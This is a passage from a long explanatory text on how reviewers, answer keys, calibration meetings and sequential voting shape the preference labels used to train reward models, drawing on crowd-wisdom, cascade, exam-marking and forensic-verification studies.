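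In the evenly connected networks, the spread of the estimates shrank by 43 percent, individual error fell by 23 percent, and the error of the group's average fell by 10 percent. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3 percent, and the group's average did not change significantly.

DeGroot's model with equal weights would have left the average unchanged. Becker attributes the improvement to accurate people changing their answers less. Someone who keeps her estimate gains influence because others keep seeing it. Accurate people's answers were usually closer to their neighbors' to begin with, but they still revised less after he accounted for this, although the correlation between a person's error and the size of her revision was then a modest 0.25. The groups in which the tendency of accurate people to revise less was strongest also improved the most.

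In the centralized networks, the spread shrank by 42 percent, almost as much, but the average did not reliably improve. The average followed the central person's first guess, with a correlation of 0.92. Its error fell by 43 percent when that guess pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away. The central person didn't have to be especially accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a first guess of 120 from the central person pulls the group in the right direction.

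Becker argues that influence probably improved the averages in Zurich too, but that the groups of 12 were too small for Lorenz and colleagues to detect the improvement. They did report a slight fall in collective error, which is consistent with this.

The improvement in the even networks depended on well-informed people sticking to their estimates. Becker's participants had little reason to give in, since their neighbors were anonymous and had no power over them. Ruth, who knows that bleach damages wool, has more to lose by resisting Paul's correction.

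### Forecasters who take turns

Becker's participants answered simultaneously. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who answered one after another on Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users could open a page showing others' earlier forecasts, and the site recorded whether they did.

Da and Huang split the forecasts for each of 2,127 earnings announcements by whether the user had opened the page showing other users' forecasts. Users who had opened it were individually more accurate for 54 percent of the announcements. But the average forecast of those who hadn't was more accurate for 59 percent, because their forecasts were more diverse.

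People who know less may be more inclined to look, so Da and Huang arranged an experiment with Estimize in 2015. The site hid the page from randomly chosen users until they had made a forecast, although they could still see Wall Street analysts' average forecast. Da and Huang matched each of these blind forecasts with one that another user made at about the same time with the page visible.

The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, but their average was closer to the actual earnings for 62 of 103 announcements. If hiding the page made no difference, chance would produce a lead that large about one time in 40.

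In the pilot, which covered 13 of these announcements, Da and Huang also compared the blind forecasts with the same users' revisions after the page reappeared. The blind average was closer to the actual earnings ten times, the revised average was closer twice, and they tied once. Many of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the two averages missed the actual earnings per share by 7.44 and 7.45 cents.

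Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from each user until that user had entered their own. Estimize's average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 57 percent of the time before the experiment and 64 percent of the time in the year after the change. Da and Huang compared the same companies in both periods and checked that growth in the number of forecasts did not explain the gain, but no part of the site kept the old design for comparison.

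Taking turns may explain why seeing other people's answers helped Becker's evenly connected groups and harmed Estimize's averages. Suppose five people post forecasts in turn. The first relies entirely on her own information, and each later person gives half the weight to her own information and half to the average of the forecasts already posted. In the final average, the first person's information has 49 percent of the weight and the last person's has 10 percent. The effective number of forecasters is 3.2, the same as in the team with a dominant lead, although nobody is in charge. The extreme case is an information cascade, in which later forecasters ignore their own information and the average is no more informative than the forecast that started the cascade.

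Some Estimize users also had more influence than others. Da and Huang measured influence from who viewed whose forecasts, using the method Google developed to rank web pages. A user's past accuracy had no bearing on her influence by this measure. When many influential users had already posted, later users who viewed others' forecasts relied even less on their own information. If influential users forecast high earnings while the company's share price was falling, the final average forecast tended to be less accurate.

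### Better individuals, unreliable averages

Individual accuracy improved in Zurich, in Becker's evenly connected networks and on Estimize, while the effect on the average varied. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 2,236 trials from six published papers. The data included the Zurich experiment, Becker's experiment, and *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2015), in which some participants discussed their estimates with others.

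Estimates moved closer together in 90 percent of the trials. Participants who revised their answers usually improved when the group's average improved. When the average got worse, those in groups without a central person were still more likely to improve than to get worse, but individuals in centralized groups did no better than chance. People with a record of accuracy on other questions benefited about as often as everyone else.

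Pilgrim and Becker also worked out when a group's average should improve in DeGroot's model. The average becomes more accurate if influence goes to accurate people, and less accurate if it goes mainly to people whose opinions are close to the group's average. Giving accurate people too much influence can also make the average worse, because even the best member may be less accurate than the average of the whole group. They could not test this part of their analysis directly, because most of the experiments did not measure how much influence each person had.

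AI models may respond to each other's estimates in a similar way. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, and their answers became slightly more accurate after they saw each other's. Accuracy improved much more when the models discussed the question.

### Which labeling teams are centralized?

Raters revise their standards as well as their answers. Each has some idea of how much a friendly tone or a neat layout should count, and adjusts it when she learns how others judge. DeGroot's model roughly describes this if we replace the rug's weight with the rater's standard.

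Review tiers come closest to a centralized network. Paul sees many raters' labels, and each rater sees his corrections but seldom another rater's work. Paul ends up with half of the influence if he listens to his raters as much as the lead in the rug example does, and with all of it if he never changes his mind. If a rater moves halfway to his standard after each round of corrections, about 3 percent of her original standard is left after five rounds.

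A fixed answer key has the same effect, because raters adjust to it. If they adjust completely, the effective number of raters is at most the number of people who wrote the key.

A calibration meeting is centralized when the lead announces her verdict first. It is more like Becker's even networks when everyone writes down a label before the group sees them all at once, though talkative or persuasive people can still gain extra influence in the discussion that follows. On an annotator forum, a task lead who answers every question is central. Without such a person, the first to reply has the same advantage as the first forecaster on Estimize. Raters who vote independently, as in *ReportLogic*, form no network while they label.

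*Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* argues that changing how strongly people respond to each other is usually easier than changing who influences whom. Labeling companies are probably an exception, because their software controls which labels a rater can see and when. They could show a rater other people's judgments only after saving hers, as Estimize did.

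## What changes when the answer is a choice between two options?

Mistaken preference labels can't offset each other the way mistaken numerical guesses can. When people guess a rug's weight, a guess that is too low offsets one that is too high, but if response A is better, every mistaken label is a B. A rater who hears a colleague's opinion can also only keep her choice or switch.

A majority of independent raters is still more reliable than one rater. Suppose each rater picks the better response 70 percent of the time. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6 percent of the time. A majority of nine is wrong 9.9 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the raters don't know each other's choices.

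### How a cascade begins

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighboring restaurants. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the person with the only tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can infer that tip. It cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51 percent chance and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

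This is an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often a cascade settles on the wrong option when both options are equally likely to be right at the start. To apply the model to labeling, suppose raters judge the same comparison one after another, and response A is better. Each rater's private impression is right 70 percent of the time. She sees the earlier labels, but not the reasons for them, and picks the response that is more likely to be better. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

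Ruth labels first and follows her impression. Ines labels second. If her impression matches Ruth's label, she gives the same label. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and she tosses a coin.

| Ruth's and Ines's impressions | Probability | Their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.49 | Both right |
| Ruth right, Ines wrong | 0.21 | Both right or split, equally likely |
| Ruth wrong, Ines right | 0.21 | Both wrong or split, equally likely |
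| Both wrong | 0.09 | Both wrong |

Both labels are therefore right 59.5 percent of the time, both are wrong 19.5 percent of the time, and they differ 21 percent of the time.

Suppose Ruth and Ines both chose B, but Paul, the third rater, has the impression that A is better. Two matching labels are right about three times as often as they are wrong (0.595 to 0.195), while Paul's own impression is right only about 2.3 times as often as it is wrong (0.7 to 0.3), so he should choose B. He would have chosen B whichever option his impression favored, so the fourth rater learns nothing from his label and should also choose B, as should everyone after her.

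If Ruth and Ines disagree, their labels cancel out and Paul is in the position Ruth was in. The process repeats until two raters in a row start a cascade. The chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 percent. By the eighth rater, only about one sequence in 500 has not settled into a cascade.

However many raters join the sequence, their majority is wrong about 25 percent of the time, which is worse than a majority of three independent raters. But copying makes each later rater right about 75 percent of the time instead of 70. As with numerical estimates, influence can make individuals more accurate while making the group less accurate.

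The raters' agreement is also misleading. If nine independent raters all gave the same label, the odds that it was right would be about 2,000 to 1. The odds would be only 3 to 1 if the raters labeled in sequence, because the last seven labels add no information.

The order of the raters matters too. If the first is right 72 percent of the time and the others 70 percent, the second and everyone after should copy her, so the whole group is wrong 28 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a group may do better if its best-informed members choose last, because those members have more reason to trust their own information. In the example, Paul should overrule two agreeing colleagues only if his impressions are right more than about 75 percent of the time.

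Because a cascade is based on so little evidence, a little more can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if each person's information is right 75 percent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time without public information. This rises to 98 percent if about ten equally reliable pieces of public information arrive along the way. Conformity that people enforce with sanctions is harder to break, and grows stronger as more people conform. A note saying that bleach damages wool could end a cascade among raters, but might not help if they agree because they fear being corrected.

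### Cascades in experiments

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Participants privately saw draws from one of them, then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, earning money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the earlier announcements made it rational to follow them. Raters' position is less clear because nobody tells them how reliable their own impressions or their colleagues' are.

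In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) used ordinary questions instead. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions, such as which of two lines was longer or which of two buildings was baroque. Participants in one condition saw how many people before them had chosen each answer, and those in the other did not.

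On 25 of the questions, people answering alone were right more often than not. Frey and van de Rijt's appendix lists the results for these questions in each of eight sessions. The majority was right 179 times out of 200 when people answered independently, and 160 times when they could see earlier answers. Independent answers produced more correct majorities in seven sessions and the same number in the eighth. But individuals were right more often when they could see earlier answers.

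Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use an example of three groups of three to show how influence can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. When people answer alone, two members of each group are right, so six of the nine people and all three majorities are correct. With influence, the mistaken person in two of the groups switches to the correct answer. In the third group, the mistaken person answers first and persuades one of the others. Seven of the nine people are now right, but only two of the three majorities are. Yang and Grenier compare this to gerrymandering because the extra correct answers are in groups whose majorities were already right.

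Frey and van de Rijt also ran an online experiment with groups of up to 100 people. Later participants eventually outvoted early mistakes on easy questions, but a wrong majority tended to persist to the end on difficult ones. In the large groups, people in the second half responded more strongly to the earlier votes than people in the first half did.

Longer sequences may not solve the problem. In *Detection of non-self-correcting nature of information cascade*, Mori, Hino and colleagues (2015) measured how strongly the first person's choice predicted later choices in sequences of about 60 people. On difficult general-knowledge questions, they found that some of this correlation would remain however long the sequence became, so a wrong majority might never correct itself.

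Seeing earlier answers can also help a group when most people would be wrong on their own, because a few correct early answers can lead the group away from a common mistake. On such questions, the majority was right in 9 percent of Frey and van de Rijt's 100-person groups when people answered independently, compared with 30 percent when they saw earlier votes. If most raters don't know that bleach ruins wool, a sequence of votes that happens to start with someone who does could produce a better label than a blind vote.

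### When everyone votes before looking

In many labeling procedures, raters record their own choices before they hear anyone else's. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) studied how seeing other people's choices affects such answers, using 60 trials with 20 people each. One question asked whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Participants answered independently, saw how the others had voted, and could then change their answers. Their pay depended on accuracy.

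In the 33 trials that started with a correct majority, the share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 that started with a wrong majority, it fell by 6.3 points. One trial began with an even split. Among the groups that changed, all 27 with a correct majority improved, and 17 of the 21 with a wrong majority got worse. In one trial, a wrong majority grew from 53 to 74 percent, although the initial lead was so small that one more vote might have reversed it.

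People who were right changed their answers 13 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for people who were wrong. In Becker's earlier experiment, a similar difference improved the average of people's numerical estimates. It didn't improve the votes, because people who see that most others agree with them have little reason to switch. Suppose 12 of 20 raters prefer the worse response. If a quarter of the other eight give in and nobody in the majority switches, the better response falls from eight votes to six. If fewer of the eight give in, it loses fewer votes, but it still doesn't gain any.

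Becker and colleagues also show that exchanging numerical ratings before voting doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose five raters use NVIDIA's scale, where positive numbers favor the second response, and the second response is better. They first give −3, −2, −1, 1 and 1, then change to −1, −1, −1, −1 and 1 after seeing each other's ratings. Their average has moved closer to the truth, from −0.8 to −0.6, but the worse response now has four votes instead of three. A developer who keeps only each rater's preferred response would see stronger support for the worse one.

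On easy questions, influence strengthened correct majorities in Becker and colleagues' trials but made them rarer in Frey and van de Rijt's. Yang and Grenier argue that the difference comes from whether people vote in turn or all vote before any influence. When people vote in turn, one or two who are wrong at the start can mislead everyone after them. When everyone votes first, a wrong answer needs much more initial support to take over. In their simulations, moderate influence made majorities on easy questions more accurate if everyone voted first and less accurate if people voted in turn.

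### Songs and comments

Many comparisons between responses have no correct answer to look up. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied choices of this kind in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

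Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. If the songs' success had depended only on people's tastes, the worlds should have produced similar results.

A song's share of the downloads varied more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the independent group. In all eight worlds, popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently seldom did badly, and those they liked least seldom did well,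 but almost any result was possible for the rest.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a study of 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed new participants reversed popularity rankings for songs. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs but not for the market as a whole, so people's own tastes still had some effect.

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of a single vote on a news site where readers voted comments up or down. The researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months (MIT News). A planted positive vote made further positive votes 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Readers tended to correct planted negative votes.

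The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether readers saw the opinions of friends or of people they disliked. Part of the effect came from more people choosing to vote. Paid raters usually can't choose which items to label, so that part wouldn't carry over to their labels. Like the participants in Becker's earlier experiment, the readers had nothing to lose by disagreeing.

### What counts as an error of taste

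Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. A similar standard can define error in preference labels when no answer is correct. The labels contain an error if the share that favors a response differs from the share of the population that would prefer it when choosing independently.

By this definition, a rater who likes headings is not making a mistake, even if most people prefer plain text. An error appears only in the labels as a whole. Small samples often differ from the population by chance. If 60 percent of people prefer one response, a majority of five independent raters will favor the other 32 percent of the time. These chance errors, unlike errors from a shared taste, tend to even out over many comparisons.

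Yang and Grenier propose a looser standard for elections, in which the outcome should match what most people would prefer independently. This standard is too loose for a reward model, which also learns from the size of the majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters would independently prefer the formatted answer, and discussion raises this to 80 percent. The same answer wins, but the reward gap grows from ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 to ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which exaggerates how much people care about formatting.

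The standard also depends on whose independent choices count. Raters may differ from the people who will use the chatbot, so labels can match the raters' tastes perfectly and still misrepresent the users'. People may also choose badly on their own because they overlooked something. If a colleague explains a joke that Ruth missed and she then prefers the funnier response, her new choice probably reflects her taste better than her first. It is therefore most useful to compare the labels with independent choices by people who understood both responses.

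### Which raters see earlier choices?

A cascade can form only if raters choose in turn and see what others chose. When several raters label a comparison without seeing each other's choices, as they did for NVIDIA and *ReportLogic*, a cascade can't start. The raters may still share a taste they learned elsewhere, but the calculation for independent majorities is a better starting point than the one for cascades.

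Wen and colleagues' raters also labeled blind, but then discussed their disagreements. This resembles the experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which people voted before seeing each other's answers. Wen and colleagues used pairs of raters, however, and two people who disagree have no majority to join, so the outcome depends on which of them gives in.

Review tiers are true sequences when each reviewer sees the existing label. Most are short, but three people are enough for a cascade. If each of the three would be right 70 percent of the time alone and the last one's choice becomes the label, the label is wrong 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when the same people vote without seeing each other's choices. This comparison would change if the final reviewer knew much more than the others, or if the others felt they had to please that reviewer.

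Calibration meetings can produce longer sequences. If a dozen raters announce their labels in turn, the procedure is close to Frey and van de Rijt's laboratory experiment, and the first two speakers have the most influence. Writing the labels down first removes that advantage, but a narrow initial majority is still likely to grow once everyone sees it, as in Becker and colleagues' trials.

Annotator forums most resemble the songs and the news site, because raters arrive at different times, see the earlier replies and decide whether to add their own. Two teams with similar tastes could settle on different rules because different people happened to reply first. But forum members usually give reasons, which the people in the cascade models cannot do. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people can see their predecessors' information as well as their choices, evidence keeps accumulating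 and can eventually reverse an early mistake. Until then, a mistaken forum rule can affect every similar comparison its readers label, whereas a mistaken cascade among three reviewers affects only one.

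## How does a reviewer's judgment spread to the raters below?

A reviewer who misjudges one comparison makes one label wrong. She can affect thousands more if the raters below her learn what she approves of, or if she helps decide who gets to be a rater. Raters can also influence the reviewer, because she may accept a rater's label if she sees it before judging the comparison herself.

### Five routes

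Paul, the reviewer who likes thorough answers and missed the bleach, can impose his judgment most directly by overwriting a rater's label. The operator can restore the rater's original choice if the software saved it.

Raters also learn from Paul's corrections. Suppose Ruth and Paul differ by 10 points in how much credit they give a response for being long, and each correction moves her 20 percent of the remaining way toward him. The gap shrinks to 8 points after one correction, 6.4 after two, about 3.3 after five and about 1.1 after ten.

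If Paul corrects a dozen raters in this way, the differences among them shrink at the same rate, even if they never speak to each other. Two raters who started 6 points apart are 2 points apart after five corrections. The variance of the raters' standards, which depends on squared differences, falls by 89 percent. In practice, the change may slow toward the end, because Paul corrects Ruth less often as she comes to agree with him.

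A rater can learn the wrong lesson from a correction that comes without an explanation. Suppose Paul reverses one of Ruth's labels because the response she chose gets a date wrong. If he doesn't say why, she may conclude that he dislikes the response's length or its jokes, and then mislabel other comparisons even though his correction was sound.

Ruth may also record the answer she expects Paul to prefer, without adopting his standard, because a rejected label can cost her money. Suppose she prefers response A but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Paul would prefer B. He checks 30 percent of her labels, and she earns nothing for those he rejects. If she records A, her chance of losing the payment is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent. If she records B, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. At a dollar per comparison, labeling honestly costs her 12 cents on average. If most of her comparisons are like this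 and the operator drops raters whose acceptance rate falls below 85 percent, she will also lose the job by labeling honestly. Paul's taste therefore also affects the 70 percent of labels he doesn't check.

In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people they would have to defend their answers, then asked for their opinions on political questions. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated opinions toward the listener's, while those who didn't know weighed more arguments on both sides. A rater may also think harder about a comparison if she expects a review but can't predict the reviewer's taste. If Paul reviews all of her work, she will soon be able to predict his taste and may shift her labels toward it.

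Operators may also remove raters who keep disagreeing with the reviewer. Suppose ten of Paul's 20 raters prefer long answers, as he does, and ten prefer short ones. Each month the operator replaces the two who disagree with him most, and one of the two newcomers prefers long answers. The number who prefer long answers then rises by one a month and reaches 16 after six months. If all the raters follow their own tastes, then even without anyone changing her mind, the longer response's share of wins in close comparisons rises from 50 to 80 percent.

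Finally, Paul's answers can become the answer key for a test that new raters have to pass. Suppose the test has 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 80 percent, the level SafeTutors required. Five are close calls in which Paul favored the longer response. An applicant who prefers the shorter response in those five, but agrees with Paul on the other 15, scores 75 percent and fails.

Firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet, have a similar problem with their tests. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a commercial test from 2023 in which the gun had fired none of the four bullets. The testing company accepted "inconclusive" as a correct answer because it was the most common response. The examiners' professional association warned that this kind of scoring could mark a skilled examiner wrong for noticing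 a clue that most people miss. Scurich and Albright reply that nobody has a reliable way to tell which examiners are skilled. In the rug example, anyone can tell which applicants are right by looking up what bleach does to wool. But if Paul's mistaken label is in the answer key, an applicant who knows about bleach will lose a point for answering correctly.

Overwriting is the only route that doesn't change the first-pass labels. So even if the operator discards Paul's edits, those labels may still reflect his taste through the other four routes, and some of that influence can continue after he leaves.

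| Route | What Paul changes | What happens after he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| He overwrites labels | The labels he opens | It stops immediately |
| Raters learn from corrections | Their standards | It lasts until other experience changes their standards |
| Raters anticipate him | The choices they record | It stops once they realize that the new reviewer has different tastes |
| The operator removes dissenters | Who does the labeling | It lasts until hiring restores the mix of tastes |
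| His answers become test items | Who qualifies | It lasts until someone rewrites the test |

### When the reviewer follows the rater

Reviewers can also accept labels too readily. Suppose Ruth and Paul each pick the worse response in 10 percent of comparisons, and their mistakes are independent. If Paul judges without seeing her labels, they agree 82 percent of the time and are both wrong 1 percent of the time. If he instead sees her labels and accepts half of them without reading the responses, agreement rises to 91 percent, but they are both wrong 5.5 percent of the time, so more than five times as many errors pass the review.

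Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, tested how much a second examiner depends on the first. Two senior examiners re-marked photocopies of 200 exam scripts. Half of the copies still showed the original marks and comments. The examiners' marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 marks when they could see the original marks and 5.51 when they couldn't, according to *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), a report by Ofqual, England's exam regulator.

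The same pattern appeared in Vidal Rodeiro's *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007), which used English and classical Greek exams. The average difference was 0.67 marks when the first marks were visible and about 2 when they were not.

These differences don't show that the examiners who saw the first marks were less accurate, since a first mark contains information and moving toward it can be sensible. But someone who then counts the two marks as separate opinions will overestimate how much evidence there is. Ofqual also describes a 2012 study in which senior examiners monitored their assistants' marking. When the seniors could see the assistants' marks, they appeared to overestimate how accurate the assistants were. An operator who judges raters by how often reviewers approve their labels could make the same mistake.

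Firearms laboratories often have a second examiner verify a match that the first has already reported. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* compared this practice with blind checking in real cases. The odds that the second examiner disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when that examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise a disagreement rate of 10 percent to 36 percent. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status.

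Scurich and Albright call nonblind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that several examiners reached the same conclusion independently. In a Rhode Island case that Scientific American describes, examiners matched two cartridge cases that different guns had fired. They overlooked that some marks had rounded corners on one and square corners on the other, and nonblind verification compounded the mistake. However, nobody knew the correct answers in the study of real cases, so it can't show whether the additional disagreements among blind examiners exposed errors or created them.

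Breast cancer screening provides better evidence on accuracy, because later tests show who had cancer. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the records of 1.1 million women. For about a third of them, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

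Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader recommended recall, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recommend recall, the second recommended it about 2.3 percent of the time, whether or not the first decision was visible. Second readers therefore seem to have copied decisions to recall but not decisions against it. Each time a second reader copied a recall decision, the woman went straight to further tests without the third opinion that a disagreement would have triggered.

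When second readers were blind, 22.1 percent of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent when they were not. The cancer detection rate was about the same. But clinics were not randomly assigned to blind reading, and the first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind. Some of the difference may therefore come from the clinics that chose blind reading rather than from the blinding.

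### Experts who saw invented scores

In these studies the first opinion was real, so a second person who followed it may have learned something. In *Social Influence among Experts*, first circulated in 2019, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested what happens when the other opinions contain no information. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to score 47 research proposals from 1 to 8. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these ranges to lie entirely above or below the reviewer's own score.

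The reviewers changed their scores 47 percent of the time, and in all but one case they moved toward the invented scores. Most changes were one point. In 30 further reviews, the reviewers saw only their own scores again and none changed a score, so the chance to revise does not explain the changes.

Everyone in the experiment was anonymous, so social pressure is an unlikely explanation. It can be powerful in other settings, such as Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which Teplitskiy and colleagues mention. Some of Asch's participants gave obviously wrong answers and later said they hadn't wanted to spoil the experimenter's results or anger the others. Unlike the medical reviewers, Ruth has reasons like these to conform, so she might change her labels more often than they changed their scores.

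The reviewers may have been acting rationally, since they didn't know that the scores were invented, and real colleagues' scores would usually have been informative. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy said that it is generally good to consider other opinions, especially those of serious experts. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) adds that grant reviewers are usually expected to reach a consensus, so some may have changed their scores to reduce inconsistency rather than because their opinion of the proposal had changed. A rater who knows that her operator measures agreement could do the same.

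Small changes in scores can still alter the result. The organizers used the original scores to make the awards, but Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated that only two of the six winning proposals would still have won under the revised scores. A rater choosing between two responses can't change a score by one point, but a similar shift in her opinion could reverse her choice if she was almost undecided.

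Criticism was also more persuasive than praise. Reviewers lowered very high scores 64 percent of the time after seeing lower ones, but raised very low scores only 24 percent of the time after seeing higher ones. For scores in the middle of the scale, it made no significant difference whether the other scores were higher or lower. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that this favors cautious proposals over bold ones, which tend to attract both very high and very low scores.

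One possible explanation is that a reviewer who gives a very low score has found a serious flaw, and other people's enthusiasm doesn't remove it. If Ruth has noticed the bleach, she should not change her mind just because three colleagues liked the response. But the same asymmetry could make raters more willing to lower a high score for an unusual response than to raise a low one. Reviewers' corrections would then push labels toward safe, unremarkable answers, even if the reviewers didn't prefer them. Nobody appears to have tested this with preference labels.

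The most highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24 percent less often than the rest, and women changed theirs about 13 percent more often than men. People who hold firm have more influence, as they did in Becker's experiment, but in this study the researchers found almost no relationship between reviewers' citation records and how close their scores were to their colleagues' average.

### Errors that open review catches

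In an open review, the reviewer sees the first decision but can still reject it. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, gave 109 fingerprint examiners prints whose true sources the researchers knew. The examiners reported 42 false matches, many of which looked like clerical errors. The researchers sent 17 of the false matches to other examiners for verification, telling them which match the first examiner had reported. None of the verifiers accepted a false match.

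The result contradicts the strongest claims against nonblind verification, but 17 false matches is a small sample. Verifiers who accepted one false match in ten would still reject all 17 about one time in six. The participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Other examiners saw a reported match and a second examiner's apparent confirmation of it. They rejected 96.5 percent of the false matches, so they failed to reject at least one. They confirmed only 73 percent of the correct matches, compared with 94.2 percent among verifiers who saw a single conclusion. The two groups examined different sets of prints, which may explain some of this gap, but the examiners who saw two conclusions clearly didn't accept everything they were shown.

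Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, also found that experts can become more cautious after seeing another person's conclusions. They gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Some also received conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally known expert or from another trained examiner. The specialists who saw these conclusions became more reluctant to declare a match, and made four errors. Medical students with no fingerprint training made 46, although there were twice as many of them. Raters who are new or working outside their expertise may behave more like the students.

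Inexperienced people may also have good reason to follow someone else. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 screenings in Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than them. Pairs that agreed more did not detect significantly more or fewer cancers, though the data were too noisy to rule out an effect. Nobody recorded when the second readers looked. De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first opinion as part of their training. This would suit new raters too, provided the operator doesn't count their labels as independent.

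An Ofqual experiment compared open and blind review. Thirty-two senior examiners re-marked 280 scripts from exams whose results had already been challenged. In one procedure, an examiner reviewed the original mark and changed it only if it couldn't be justified. In another, an examiner marked a clean copy, and the new mark replaced the old one. In a third, two examiners marked clean copies separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a mark.

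Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging all the blind marks it had received. Of the original marks, 74 percent were within two marks of this estimate. Two blind marks followed by a discussion raised the share to 86 percent. Open review came second, generally 5 or 6 percentage points behind, and a single blind re-mark did worse still.

The blind marks helped determine the estimated true scores, which gave both blind procedures an advantage, so the two-examiner procedure's lead over open review may be partly artificial. Open review beat the single blind re-mark despite this disadvantage, which makes that result more convincing. An open reviewer can combine her own judgment with the first examiner's, whereas a single blind re-mark replaces the first mark with one person's opinion.

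Ofqual also tried ignoring any change of up to two or three marks, on the theory that such changes just replace one defensible mark with another. This made the marks less accurate than keeping the reviewers' small changes. An operator who discards all of a reviewer's edits to remove the effect of her taste would also lose some real corrections.

### When a blind second label is enough

In blind re-labeling, a second person judges the comparison without seeing the first label. This works well against careless errors because two people seldom make the same one. Suppose every rater clicks the wrong response 5 percent of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, Ruth makes 50 such errors. If Paul's blind labels replace hers, there are still 50 errors, mostly on different comparisons. If the operator compares the two sets of labels instead, they differ about 95 times, and a third blind rater can settle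 those. About seven errors remain, and no rater has influenced another.

The benefit therefore depends on keeping both labels, resolving the disagreements, and having a second person who can see what the first one missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) found that blinded second readers in a Dutch screening program detected 82 cancers in addition to the 616 that the first readers had found. They also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. The program could accept these false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A preference label has no equally safe default, so someone has to decide which of the two raters is right.

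Two people who judge blind can still make the same mistake. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* looked at cases in which an examiner wrongly concluded that two prints came from different sources. A second examiner working blind would have disagreed with 81 percent of these mistakes and repeated the other 19 percent. Examiners made this mistake only 8.8 percent of the time when two prints came from the same source, so a second examiner was about twice as likely to make it when the first already had. If neither Ruth nor Paul knows what bleach does to wool, a blind label from Paul will confirm her mistake. Someone with the relevant knowledge, or time to look it up, would help more than another blind opinion.

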